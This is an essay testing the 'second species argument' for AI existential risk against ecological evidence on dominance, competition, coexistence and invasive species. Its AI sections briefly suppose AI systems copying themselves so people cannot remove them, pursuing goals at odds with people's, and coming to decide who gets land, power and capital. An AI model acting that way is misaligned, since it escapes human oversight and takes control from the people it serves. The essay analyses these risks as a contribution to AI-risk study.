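# Which traits let one species dominate others, and which of them AI systems share

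## What does it mean for a species to dominate?

In ecology, a dominant species is one that makes up a large share of the life in a place, or one that strongly affects how everything else there lives. Grasses dominate a prairie in this sense. When people call humans the dominant species on Earth, they usually mean that humans decide what happens to other species, such as which forests stay standing, which animals get to breed, and whether a gorilla population survives the next few decades. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have this sense in mind when they argue that humans hold their position because they are more intelligent than other animals, so machines more intelligent than humans could take it from them. That is partly a claim about biology, and ecologists and evolutionary biologists have a good deal of evidence on why some species thrive at the expense of others. But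 much of that evidence concerns dominance in the ecological sense, so testing the argument requires distinguishing the two senses.

### The second species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, breaks the argument into three steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or to its long-term future.)

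1. Humans dominate other animals, to the point of driving some extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. This step joins an observation (when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it) to an explanation (they get it because they are cognitively more capable).
2. Therefore, if another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what would have made that future worth having will go with it.
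3. AI will become that "species".

A second version, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, credits human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities" and concludes that AI will dominate humans. Including coordination matters because a species might owe its position more to what its members do together than to how clever each one is.

Several well-known writers have put the idea more loosely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2015 why the chimpanzees had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", and answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine could do the same. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls it the gorilla problem, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. Richard Ngo, in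 *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), argues that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and that AIs will eventually outdo humans at the tasks that keep humans in control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans do.) Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives a version with one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". He likes the intuition but calls the logic "very far from airtight".

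Ngo's version is the most careful of these because *AGI safety from first principles* also includes premises about motive: the machines would be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals, and by default those goals would conflict with what people want. Step 2 needs a premise like this, because a more capable species that wanted humans to flourish might take control of the future without ruining it.

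One objection AI Impacts lists is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them in any sense. How much this weakens the argument depends on which sense of domination the argument relies on.

### Abundance, impact and control

The simplest meaning is abundance, measured by how many individuals or how much living mass a species has relative to others. *Understanding different dominance patterns in western Amazonian forests* uses abundance alone. It ranks species from most to least abundant and labels as dominant the top species that together account for half of the total. By this definition, a species can be dominant without doing anything in particular to its neighbours.

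Other ecologists want the label to imply an effect. Avolio, Forrestel and colleagues (2019), in *Demystifying dominant species*, reviewed existing definitions and found that different authors meant different things by the term. They proposed defining dominance by a species' local abundance, its ubiquity across the landscape, and its impact on the community and the ecosystem. They also pooled the results of removal experiments, in which researchers take a species out and record what changes. Removing a species that the experimenters had identified as dominant can significantly alter how the ecosystem functions and which species make up the community, though the effects may vary widely.

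Every year for 23 years, researchers removed the dominant grass from five plots in each of two adjacent grasslands in New Mexico and left five other plots in each alone. These grasses normally supply over 80% of the plant growth above ground. Ohlert, Hallmark and colleagues (2025) report in *The role of dominant species in community organization and aboveground production* that more of the other species grew where the dominant one was gone, but total growth fell. In one grassland, the remaining plants fully made up for the loss after 16 years. In the other, a kilometre away with similar soil and climate, they never did. A dominant grass therefore suppresses its neighbours, but how much growth the ecosystem loses without it depends on the grass and on which plants are there to replace it.

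Abundance and impact usually go together in experiments like these. In a temperate grassland, *Biodiversity loss disrupts seasonal carbon dynamics in a species‐rich temperate grassland* (2025) found that removing the single most dominant grass cut plant mass above ground by about 30%, while removing all the subordinate and rare species made no difference to it. But a species can also have an effect out of proportion to its numbers, and ecologists call such a species a keystone species. They measure the disproportion with an index of community importance (CI), which in the form that Avolio and colleagues adapted reads:

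CI = (t_A − t_B) / t_A × 1 / (r_A − r_B)

Here t is a property of the community (such as plant production or the number of species), r is the species' relative abundance, and A and B are two sites. In a removal experiment, B is the site without the species, so r_B is zero. Suppose a grass makes up a tenth of a meadow and removing it cuts production by 30%. Then CI = 0.3 × 1/0.1 = 3, which means the loss is three times what we would expect from the grass's share of the meadow.

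Loiselle, Proulx and Pellerin (2025), in *Adapting the concept of functionally dominant species for observational data*, applied a modified index to 37 wetlands around a lake in Québec. Of the 335 plant species there, 12 had a disproportionate association with the number of plant species at a site, and only three of the 12 were among the five most abundant plants in their type of wetland. Because this was a survey and not a removal experiment, some of the 12 may just grow well in the same conditions as many other species. The index also tends to give rare plants large values because it divides by differences in abundance. The result is weak evidence about any one plant, but it shows how much a list of "important" species can differ from a list of common ones.

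The third meaning of dominance is control, which is what people have in mind when they call humans dominant. CARTA's *Ecological Dominance*, a reference entry from a research centre on human origins, describes human ecological dominance as succeeding in an environment and also having relative control over it. Control over another species is the power to decide whether it lives, where, and in what numbers. Control differs from impact because the controlling species directs the outcome towards its own goals. Plants have about as large an impact on land animals as one group can have on another, since the animals would starve without them, but plants cannot choose which animals to feed and which to starve, as a farmer can.

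### What the weights of living things show

Biomass, the total weight of all living members of a group, lets ecologists compare organisms of very different sizes. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates it for all life by weight of carbon, which leaves out the water in living bodies. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed count for mammals, and the Weizmann Institute of Science's summary of that count, *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023), gives the figure for cattle. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) discusses an estimate by Schultheiss and colleagues of 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every human. The table converts the live weights of cattle and humans (420 and 390 million tonnes) to carbon by dividing them by six.

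| Group | Million tonnes of carbon | Source | Control over other species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450,000 | Bar-On and colleagues | None |
| Bacteria | 70,000 (uncertain by a factor of ten) | Bar-On and colleagues | None |
| Cattle | about 70 | Weizmann Institute of Science | None |
| Humans | about 65 | Greenspoon and colleagues | Extensive but uneven |
| Antarctic krill | about 50 | Bar-On and colleagues | None |
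| Ants | about 12 | Fayle and Klimes | Slight: some ants farm fungi |

Plants, bacteria and ants are large groups of species, so it is fairer to compare a single species with krill or cattle. Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean, has nearly the mass of humanity but controls nothing.

The ant figure is probably too low. Fayle and Klimes point out that the count relies on leaf-litter samples and misses many ants in the soil and treetops. Earlier estimates ran as high as 100 million tonnes of carbon, more than all humans. When the number fell, nobody thought ants had become less dominant. Bacteria outweigh humans by roughly a thousand to one on the 2018 figures. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025) puts bacteria and similar single-celled organisms at about 200 billion tonnes, which is still hundreds of times the mass of humanity.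 About 90% of bacterial mass is deep underground, where cells take months to thousands of years to replace themselves. These bacteria make no decisions about humans, who in turn decide very little about them. The observation in step 1 of the argument holds best for large land animals.

Biomass is a poor measure of dominance because it doesn't show which species controls the other. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the live weight of all mammals at about 1,100 million tonnes, of which cattle make up 38%, humans 36% and wild mammals 5%. The article takes humanity's share as a sign of its dominance ("The dominance of humans is clear"). By that measure, cattle are slightly more dominant than humans. The gap is small enough that better data could reverse the order, but humans would still control the number of cattle in either case.

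Cattle are so abundant because humans control them, choosing which ones breed, clearing land for them and growing their feed. Over the past 100,000 years, the mass of wild mammals fell by roughly 85%, in large part because of humans, while the total mass of mammals on land rose several times over, according to Our World in Data. Humans pushed some species' numbers up and others' down, so total mass alone doesn't show which species is in control. Human control also doesn't always produce the numbers people want. White-tailed deer and wild boar rank near the top among wild land mammals partly because of human activity, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, and people in some areas now regard them as pests.

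### What the AI argument needs

Step 2 of the second species argument is about losing control over the future, so "dominate" has to mean control here, not just abundance. Data centres could run billions of copies of a model that does what people ask, and in ecological terms those copies would be closer to cattle than to humans. A few systems with authority over an army or a financial system might hold a great deal of control.

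Ecologists mostly record whether a newly arrived species forms a lasting population, how far it spreads, and what share of a community it ends up with. Many species have succeeded by these measures, but the argument about AI concerns the kind of dominance humans have over other species, and humans are roughly the only example of it. Because humans combined intelligence with language, cooperation, tools and accumulated culture, it is hard to credit any single trait.

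The mismatch limits what the evidence can show, but the evidence is still useful. A population that cannot sustain itself will not control anything for long unless somebody else keeps it going, so findings about survival and spread are relevant to a precondition of control. They are more directly relevant to takeover scenarios in which AI systems copy themselves widely and people cannot remove them. If a trait does little even for survival and spread, that is evidence against the idea that it brings power automatically. The trait may still have mattered for humans, perhaps only in combination with others or above some threshold. The mismatch also makes comparing elephants with moths less conclusive than it seems, since moths may well outnumber elephants but neither animal controls the other.

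### AI systems as populations

To carry findings from ecology over to machines, it helps to have a few of the field's basic quantities. A population's growth rate, r, is how fast it grows per head when nothing limits it. Its carrying capacity, K, is the size that the available resources can sustain. The simplest model that joins the two is the logistic equation, in which N is the current number of individuals:

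dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the population doubles about every 0.69/r units of time. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. A higher r brings the population close to K sooner, but in this model it doesn't change K.

The AI counterpart of an individual organism is an instance, one running copy of a model. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it behaves, and many instances can share the same weights. The number of instances rises when a person or a program starts more copies. Because a new copy doesn't need time to mature, the growth rate, r, can be very high. The tighter limit is usually the carrying capacity, K, which depends on the available chips and electricity and rises as people build more data centres.

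"Species" fits less well, and AI Impacts keeps the word in quotation marks. Biologists commonly define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another, and offspring inherit their parents' genes with small variations. AI instances don't breed, and a new model may start from its predecessor's weights, train on its predecessor's output, or be trained from scratch by the same engineers. Two instances of the same model can be more alike than identical twins, while two companies' models may share no weights but have learned from much the same text. The closest equivalent to a species is probably an AI lineage, meaning a model, the models derived from it, and the running instances of each.

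The word "species" also suggests that all AI systems are on one side. Step 3 treats AI as a single species competing with humanity, but separate AI lineages could compete with each other at least as hard as any of them competes with people, and humans have never acted as a single side either.

A species' niche is the set of resources and conditions it needs to sustain a population, and niche overlap is how far two species need the same ones. The idea extends fairly easily to AI instances, which need chips, electricity, cooling and land for buildings. Humans need food and breathable air, which AI instances don't, but they also need land, water and, by now, electricity. The overlap is partial, and it leads to conflict only where one side's use leaves too little for the other.

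## When does one species drive out another, and when do they coexist?

Two species that need the same resources may share a place indefinitely, or one may take so much that the other dies out there. Ecologists call the second outcome competitive exclusion. The outcome depends on how much their niches overlap and how evenly matched they are. Ecologists usually start their analysis with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra.

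### The Lotka-Volterra equations

The equations extend the logistic equation to two species by letting each use up some of the other's carrying capacity. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, write them in this form:

dN1/dt = r1 N1 (1 − (N1 + a12 N2) / K1)

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (1 − (N2 + a21 N1) / K2)

The competition coefficient a12 measures how much one individual of species 2 harms species 1, relative to the harm from one more individual of species 1. It is 0 if species 2 has no effect on species 1, and 1 if a member of species 2 harms species 1 as much as one of its own members does.

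Suppose a place can sustain 1,000 individuals of species 1 alone or 800 of species 2 alone (K1 = 1000, K2 = 800), and both competition coefficients are 0.5. One species can exclude the other if, once it fills the place, a few newcomers of the other cannot multiply. A full population of species 2 limits species 1 as much as 400 members of species 1 would (0.5 × 800). That is below 1,000, so species 1 grows. A full population of species 1 limits species 2 as much as 500 members of species 2 would (0.5 × 1,000), which is below 800, so species 2 grows too. Neither can exclude the other, and the populations settle at 800 of species 1 and 400 of species 2, where both species are at capacity (800 + 0.5 × 400 = 1,000, and 400 + 0.5 × 800 = 800).

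If both coefficients rise to 0.9, a full population of species 1 limits species 2 as much as 900 members of species 2 would. That exceeds species 2's carrying capacity of 800, so species 2 shrinks even when it is rare. A full population of species 2 limits species 1 only as much as 720 members of species 1 would, which is below species 1's carrying capacity of 1,000, so species 1 keeps growing until species 2 is gone. With these carrying capacities, exclusion replaces coexistence when the coefficients reach 0.8.

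The outcome can also depend on which species is established first. If both carrying capacities are 1,000 and both coefficients are 1.2, a full population of either species limits the other's growth as much as 1,200 of the other's own members would. That exceeds the other's carrying capacity, so the second species can't get established. Coefficients above 1 mean that each species harms the other more than itself, for example by attacking it or poisoning the soil.

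These comparisons don't include the growth rates r1 and r2. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, write the growth per head of a species that is still rare as r times a term whose sign depends only on the carrying capacities and competition coefficients. In the example with coefficients of 0.9, species 2's growth per head is −0.125 × r2, so doubling r2 would only make it disappear twice as fast. In the example with coefficients of 1.2, growth rate can affect which species wins if both reach an empty place at about the same time and the faster breeder builds up its numbers first.

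This result comes from one model and depends on treating r and K as separate quantities. A change that lets an animal raise more young may well increase both. *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects* (Zou and Rudolf, 2023) uses a model with yearly steps, in which growth does affect competitive advantage. If one species can multiply 21-fold in an uncrowded year and its competitor 11-fold, the first has a twofold advantage, other things being equal, because the model subtracts one from each growth factor before comparing them (20/10).

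### Overlap and advantage

The ecologist Peter Chesson restated the conditions for exclusion in terms that are easier to carry over to other cases. Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, separates how much two species compete from which of them is better at it. The first quantity is niche overlap, ρ. The second is the ratio of the species' average fitnesses, κ1/κ2, which we can think of as species 1's competitive advantage. In Chesson's model, a species' fitness depends on how much of the available resources it can harvest, minus what it needs to replace its own losses, divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in supply. The species coexist when:

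ρ < κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, ρ is the square root of a12 × a21. When the two coefficients are equal, as they are here, ρ is simply their common value and the advantage is K1/K2. The same three cases then look like this:

| Carrying capacities | Overlap (ρ) | Advantage of species 1 | Advantages that allow coexistence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 800 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 to 2 | Coexistence at 800 and 400 |
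| 1,000 and 800 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.9 to 1.11 | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| Equal | 1.2 | 1 | None | The established species stays |

A species with a fitness advantage of 1.25 can coexist with its competitor when their overlap is 0.5, but drives it out when the overlap is 0.9. Chesson writes that a fitter species "only harms that other species to the extent that they overlap". Even at an overlap of 0.5, an advantage of more than 2 excludes the weaker species.

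In Chesson's account, a predator can also let the weaker of two competitors survive by killing many of the stronger one. The stronger species must then consume more just to keep its numbers steady, which lowers its fitness.

Overlap and advantage are less separate than the formula suggests. Song and colleagues show that in models that include the resources themselves, a change that reduces overlap almost always changes the advantage too, sometimes enough to undo the benefit of less overlap. They also warn against extending the two-species rule to larger communities. With three or more competitors, some species may die out even if every species can grow when rare, because the arrival of one species can eliminate another that a third needs to survive.

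Real populations also rise and fall by chance. Badali and Zilman added random births and deaths to the equations for two evenly matched species. As long as overlap was incomplete, the time until one species died out grew exponentially with carrying capacity, so large populations could coexist almost indefinitely. At complete overlap, nothing restored a species' numbers after chance losses, and extinction came much sooner. A newcomer's chance of getting established fell linearly as overlap rose and depended little on the size of the resident population.

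### Surviving on the least

The coefficients measure how much two species compete but don't explain why. The ecologist David Tilman's theory explains it by how the species use a resource. Suppose one alga can keep its numbers steady with 2 micrograms of phosphate in a litre of water, while another needs 3. When phosphate is plentiful, both grow and use it up. Once the level falls below 3, the second alga declines while the first keeps growing, until the first is alone in water that holds 2 micrograms per litre. Tilman called the level a species needs to keep its numbers steady R*, and his rule is that the species with the lowest R* for the limiting resource wins. A species that grows quickly in rich water can therefore lose to a slower one that needs less.

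The R* rule has done well in experiments, though reviews disagree on how well. A 2005 review by Miller and colleagues counted eight papers that supported the rule and five that did not. *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?* (2007) found that 12 of the same 13 papers supported it. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a survey of 25 studies of phytoplankton (the drifting algae and bacteria that live on sunlight), all but two of which strongly supported the rule. Most of the evidence comes from phytoplankton and a few grasslands, as *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* points out, so it is weaker evidence about animals that fight, learn or move away.

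Species that compete for two or more resources can coexist by dividing them up. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* gives Tilman's two conditions for coexistence: a different resource must limit each species, and each must consume more of the resource that limits it most. For example, two algae can share a lake if one runs short of nitrogen and the other of phosphorus. In a uniform and unchanging place, the number of species that coexist this way can't exceed the number of limiting resources.

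A lake or a patch of ocean can hold dozens of phytoplankton species, even though they seem to need the same few nutrients. G. E. Hutchinson drew attention to this puzzle in 1961, and ecologists still call it the paradox of the plankton. Part of the answer is that nutrients aren't the only resources. Burson and colleagues (2019) found that species limited by a single nutrient could coexist by using different colours of light. Conditions also change from place to place and week to week, so the best competitor in May may not be the best in July. Exclusion can also be slow. In models by Carmel and colleagues (2017), niche overlap intensifies competition, but species with similar competitive ability can take a very long time to displace each other.

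### How well traits predict the winner

If certain traits make a species dominant, ecologists should be able to measure those traits and predict which species will win. *Testing the trait-based community framework* (Funk and Wolf, 2016) examined this with Italian ryegrass, which has invaded grasslands in California. Funk and Wolf grew it in metre-deep pots with each of ten other species, chosen to range from very similar to very different in how they use water and nutrients. Similarity explained none of the variation in how much the ryegrass suffered, although the most similar species should have held it back most if overlap in resource use decided the outcome.

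Three traits did predict how much a species held back the ryegrass. The effect was stronger in species that put less of their weight into roots (a correlation of −0.89 with the ratio of root to shoot), had longer, thinner roots (0.83), or had less nitrogen in their leaves (−0.74). Funk and Wolf examined eleven traits, so chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as the one for leaf nitrogen about 15% of the time, but the root results are less likely to be due to chance. None of the three traits predicted how well a species itself withstood the ryegrass. Only seed size helped predict that.

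The winning traits also differed between experiments. In another grassland on the same kind of soil, Kraft and colleagues had found that large plants with deep, thick roots were the better competitors, nearly the opposite result. The two experiments used different sets of species, and Funk and Wolf suggest that whether a trait is an advantage depends on which other species are present.

Adler, Fajardo and colleagues (2013), in *Trait-based tests of coexistence mechanisms*, use a simulation to explain why traits alone are not enough to predict whether species will coexist. The simulated plants differed only in seed size. Large seeds could survive on poor ground, but small-seeded plants produced more seeds. Seed size gave one species an advantage on uniform ground, and only that species survived. But many species survived on patchy ground because seed size separated them, with large seeds on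 the poor patches and small seeds on the rich ones. Even in this simple simulation, where seed size was the only way to share the ground, a standard statistical test detected the sharing in just 9 of 30 moderately patchy communities and 22 of 30 very patchy ones.

Overlap looks much more important in a larger body of data. *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups* (Buche, Spaak and colleagues, 2022) put measurements for 953 pairs of plants, phytoplankton, bacteria and yeasts on a common scale and used the theory to predict which pairs would coexist in the long run. Niche difference, which is roughly 1 minus the overlap, had a median of 0.864 in the pairs predicted to coexist and 0.019 in the others. Competitive advantage hardly differed between the two groups. Because the prediction depends on both overlap and advantage, the groups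 had to differ in at least one of them, but the difference could have been in advantage instead of overlap.

Most of these pairs already lived in the same area, so pairs in which one species would quickly have eliminated the other were probably missing. Buche and colleagues note that studies of species without a shared history found a stronger role for competitive advantage, which fits the ryegrass experiment. Long coexistence among established species is therefore poor evidence that a new competitor, including AI, will coexist with them.

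### The advantage of the established species

Newcomers often do badly because the residents have already taken the space, light and water. Van Steijn, Kardol and colleagues (2025), in *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits*, grew 15 grassland species in every possible pair, planting the two seedlings either together or three weeks apart. After ten weeks of growth, the late arrivals weighed on average 73% less than plants of the same age that had started alongside their neighbour. *The exotic species Senecio inaequidens pays the price for arriving late* reports a larger effect for that invasive plant, which made up 96% of the plant mass above ground when sown before the native species, 40% when sown with them, and under 0.6% when sown after them.

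The head start in these experiments differs somewhat from the lasting lockout in the example with coefficients of 1.2, which requires the early species to become so numerous that the other can never increase. Zou and Rudolf reviewed 268 experiments on the order of arrival and found that about 42% lasted no more than one generation, too short for the early species to multiply. In many of these, the early individuals were simply bigger or more aggressive. For instance, young dragonflies that hatch early can grow large enough to eat those that hatch later. It is often unknown whether such an advantage lasts for many generations.

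Cooperation can also produce a threshold. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of collaborating AI agents that grows rapidly only above a critical size.

### What humans and AI systems both need

Nobody has measured a competition coefficient between people and AI systems, so any statement about their overlap is a rough judgement.

| Resource | What people need it for | What AI systems need it for | Overlap |
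|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Homes, transport, industry | Running and cooling chips | Growing as companies build data centres |
| Land | Farms, housing, nature | Data centres and power plants | Small overall, but could grow with energy use |
| Water | Drinking, irrigation | Cooling, making chips | Mostly local, worst in dry areas |
| Capital | Housing, factories, roads | Chips, data centres | Growing with investment in AI |
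| Paid work | Income to live on | Revenue that pays for more instances | Growing as AI agents take on longer tasks |
| Food | Survival | Nothing | None directly |
| Breathable air | Survival | Nothing | None directly |

If we count only physical needs, the overlap between people and AI systems is well short of complete. By Chesson's condition, people could coexist with a competitor that had up to a fivefold advantage if the overlap were 0.2, or up to a hundredfold advantage if it were 0.01. But if AI systems became thousands of times better than people at obtaining and using what both need, even a small overlap could be enough to push people out.

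Paid work is probably the most important overlap between people and AI systems at present, because people need an income to buy things AI systems don't use, such as food. Tilman's rule has a rough counterpart here, with the price of a task in place of the level of phosphate. A human worker can't keep doing a task for less than it costs to live, while an AI instance can keep going as long as the price covers its chips and electricity. If the AI does the task equally well for less, competition will push the price down towards its running costs, and people will leave that kind of work.

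People could keep some work, either because customers want a human to do it or because it isn't worth using a scarce chip on. Two species of algae coexist in a similar way when each runs short of a different nutrient. Unlike algae, people may also live on savings, property or public support.

AI lineages overlap with each other far more than with humanity, since they run on the same chips and often serve the same customers. When overlap is close to 1, a small advantage is enough for one lineage to displace another, and companies retire models when a better one can do the same job. That competition could also affect people, but the two-species rule can't predict how, as Song and colleagues' warning about larger communities implies.

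One population can also damage another without competing with it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's systemic environmental risks, focuses on harm to climate, fresh water and biodiversity that comes more from how AI changes the wider economy than from AI's own use of resources. If AI made it cheaper to clear forests or drain aquifers, people's food supply could suffer even though AI systems don't need food.

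*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems, and discusses the limits of this approach and what it might mean for policy. Applying any such model to AI raises the problem of ownership.

The Lotka-Volterra equations treat resources as open to any individual that can reach them, but humans own the land, the power stations and the chips. An AI instance gets electricity because a company buys it, so when a data centre outbids a factory for power, the competitors are two groups of people. People could lower the carrying capacity for AI instances by taxing or limiting data centres. This would make the stronger competitor more expensive to sustain, and so act like the predator in Chesson's account. Owners can also sustain a population that would lose in open competition, as farmers do with cattle. AI systems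 still rely on people to build and repair the machines they run on.

Humans are also the established species, with laws and institutions that favour them. But in the experiments on late arrivals, the newcomers had to compete with residents that were already using the resources. Companies bring AI systems into the economy and supply them with electricity, data and customers, so these systems avoid much of the resistance that newcomers usually face.

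Ownership protects people only while they can enforce it and make the decisions themselves. If AI systems came to run companies, direct investment and advise the officials who allocate land and power, people might remain the owners on paper while AI systems determined who got what. The Lotka-Volterra model would then describe competition between people and AI systems better than it does now, and people would have more reason to worry about overlap in the resources the two use.

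## Do numbers and fast reproduction predict success?

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, growth rates don't affect whether one species can exclude another. But a newcomer usually starts with few individuals, and a small population can die out by chance before competition matters much. If five founders are each equally likely to be male or female, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five are the same sex and the population dies out. With 20 founders, the chance is about 1 in 500,000. A species that arrives in large numbers avoids most such accidents, and one that breeds quickly doesn't stay small for long. Numbers and fast reproduction could therefore help a newcomer even if they don't decide the competition later.

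### Introduced species as a natural experiment

People have moved thousands of species to places the species could not have reached on their own, which gives ecologists something close to an experiment. A species that arrived somewhere naturally and died out usually leaves no trace, so nobody can compare it with the species that survived. But when people released animals, they often recorded which ones, where, and whether any were still there decades later.

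*Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, a factsheet from the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, reports that more than 37,000 species have established populations outside their native range. More than 3,500 of them are invasive, which IPBES defines as having spread and done harm. Many ecologists use the word for any introduced species that spreads widely. Among established species, 6% of plants, 14% of vertebrates and 22% of invertebrates become invasive.

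Before that, a species has to get through several stages. People transport it, it escapes or they release it (introduction), it forms a self-sustaining population (establishment), and it expands its range (spread). Most species don't complete every stage. *Quantifying global colonization pressures of alien vertebrates from wildlife trade* identifies 7,780 species of land vertebrates in the live animal trade. Traders sell about 86% of them outside their native range, and about 12% of those have established populations. Many of the others may never have escaped.

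The main flaw in this experiment is that people don't choose at random which species to move. Researchers partly get around this by analysing each stage separately. To find out what helps a species spread, for example, they compare species that spread with species that established a population but stayed where they were.

### Fast and slow breeders

Ecologists have two rival theories about which species should do best when they start with a small population. The older theory favours species that mature early and have many young, because they quickly become too numerous for bad luck to wipe out. The newer one favours species that live long and spread their breeding over many attempts, because a bad year does them less harm.

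The slow strategy could win because it loses less in bad years. Suppose a fast breeder triples its numbers in a good year and loses 80% of them in a bad year, while a slow breeder grows by 30% in a good year and loses 10% in a bad one. The fast breeder has higher average growth, but after one good year and one bad year, 1,000 fast breeders have become 600, and 1,000 slow breeders have become 1,170. After five good years and five bad ones, about 80 fast breeders and 2,200 slow breeders are left. A long-lived animal can also skip breeding when conditions are poor and use the time to learn where the food and predators are.

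The fast theory fits mammals better. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) compared 518 species with full data on breeding and lifespan, 172 of which people had introduced somewhere. The analysis accounted for the tendency of related species to have similar traits. Larger litters predicted both establishment and spread, and more frequent litters probably helped with spread too. *Fast life history traits promote invasion success in amphibians and reptiles* (Allen, Street and Capellini, 2017) used the same method on 147 amphibian and 402 reptile species. Fast traits helped again, though which traits helped varied.

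| Group | Stage | Species compared | What raised the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | Establishment | 149 | 3.8% for each extra offspring in a litter |
| Mammals | Spread | 74 | 4.9% for each extra offspring, 3.8% for each extra litter a year |
| Amphibians | Establishment | 59 | 2.3% for each extra egg in a clutch, 6% for each millimetre less in body length |
| Amphibians | Spread | 36 | 4.4% for each year earlier that they mature |
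| Reptiles | Establishment | 111 | 2.8% for each extra clutch a year |
| Reptiles | Spread | 53 | 1.6% for each year less of breeding life |

These effects are modest. Based on the figure for establishment, a mammal with six young in a litter would be about 16% more likely to establish than one with two, which might mean a 70% chance instead of 60%. The percentages are averages over very different species, so they can't be added up indefinitely for animals such as frogs, some of which lay thousands of eggs at a time. The evidence on spread in amphibians and reptiles is also limited, since only 11 species in each group spread.

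Longer breeding lives probably helped mammals establish themselves, which fits the slow theory better. But spreading reproduction over many small attempts, which is central to that theory, made no clear difference in mammals or reptiles.

### Why birds are different

The best support for the slow theory comes from birds. *Avian invasions*, Vall-llosera's doctoral thesis, contains an early version of a study that the ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues published in *Science* in 2012. It covers 2,760 introductions of 428 bird species. Of these introductions, 1,292 (47%) led to a population that lasted at least 20 years without declining. For each species, the researchers calculated a maximum growth rate from its fecundity, age at first breeding and lifespan. This rate did not predict which introductions succeeded. Species with larger clutches did slightly worse, but that link disappeared once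 the analysis included brain size.

Brood value, the share of a bird's lifetime reproduction that depends on a single brood, did predict success. A bird that raises two broods a year for ten years makes 20 breeding attempts, so each accounts for a twentieth of the total. The study's estimate implies that a species with ten times as many breeding attempts as another had about ten times the odds of establishing. The odds were still about eight times as high in a smaller set of 635 introductions, where the researchers could also account for the number of birds released, brain size and the range of habitats a species uses.

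Vall-llosera also reports simulations that suggest why growth rate matters so little. Each simulated population started with between 2 and 100 adult birds and ran for 100 years. Faster growth made a population less likely to die out by chance, but mainly when it had very few founders. Populations that could grow by more than 30% a year were almost certain to survive, so even faster growth made little difference. The simulations assumed that the birds had found a suitable place to live, but real populations often fail because they lack one, and fast breeding can't fix that.

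Allen and colleagues offer several reasons why birds might differ from other land vertebrates. Birds live unusually long for their size, and in one model high fecundity raises the risk of extinction in long-lived species but not in short-lived ones. The age of the released animals may matter too. People nearly always release land vertebrates as adults, and an adult of a fast-breeding species can produce many young that soon breed themselves. Eggs or juveniles of the same species would be in much more danger, and Allen and colleagues found no amphibian or reptile that had established a population from eggs.

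Each theory seems to hold for only some animals, which makes it hard to apply either one to machines. Fast breeding helps short-lived animals whose populations start from a few adults, but it doesn't seem to help animals that can survive a bad year and breed again later.

### Fish and plants

Some fish combine the two strategies. Su, Mertel and colleagues (2023), in *Species invasiveness and community invasibility of North American freshwater fish fauna*, trained a statistical model to predict how many of more than 1,800 US watersheds each non-native fish had colonised. Fecundity accounted for 29.2% of the model's predictive weight, an index of how much people use the species for 24.1%, and traits related to size and lifespan for 17.5%. The model explained 42.2% of the variation between species.

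The number of watersheds a fish species occupied varied little with egg count up to about 1,000 eggs per female, rose steeply above that, and levelled off at about 100,000. Larger and longer-lived fish also tended to do better, but some of that advantage may be due to people, since anglers and fish farmers prefer big fish and release a lot of them.

The top predators have the most power over other fish, in the sense that they can eat them, but they were not among the best colonisers. The muskellunge, a large pike, has established itself in 25 watersheds outside its native range, and the great snakehead in one. The common carp, which eats almost anything, has established itself in 1,126.

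Fast reproduction seems to help plants too. New conditions may have changed invasive plants in the places they invaded, so Jelbert, Stott and colleagues (2015), in *Invasiveness of plants is predicted by size and fecundity*, measured plants in Cornwall, where they are native. They compared five pairs of related species. People have introduced both species in each pair abroad, but only one has become invasive. The invasive species had thicker stems and produced more seeds, even for their size. For example, wild carrot makes about 934 seeds per flower head, while sea holly, its non-invasive relative, makes about 44. But five pairs is a small sample, and in one of them the invasive species produced fewer seeds for its size than its relative did.

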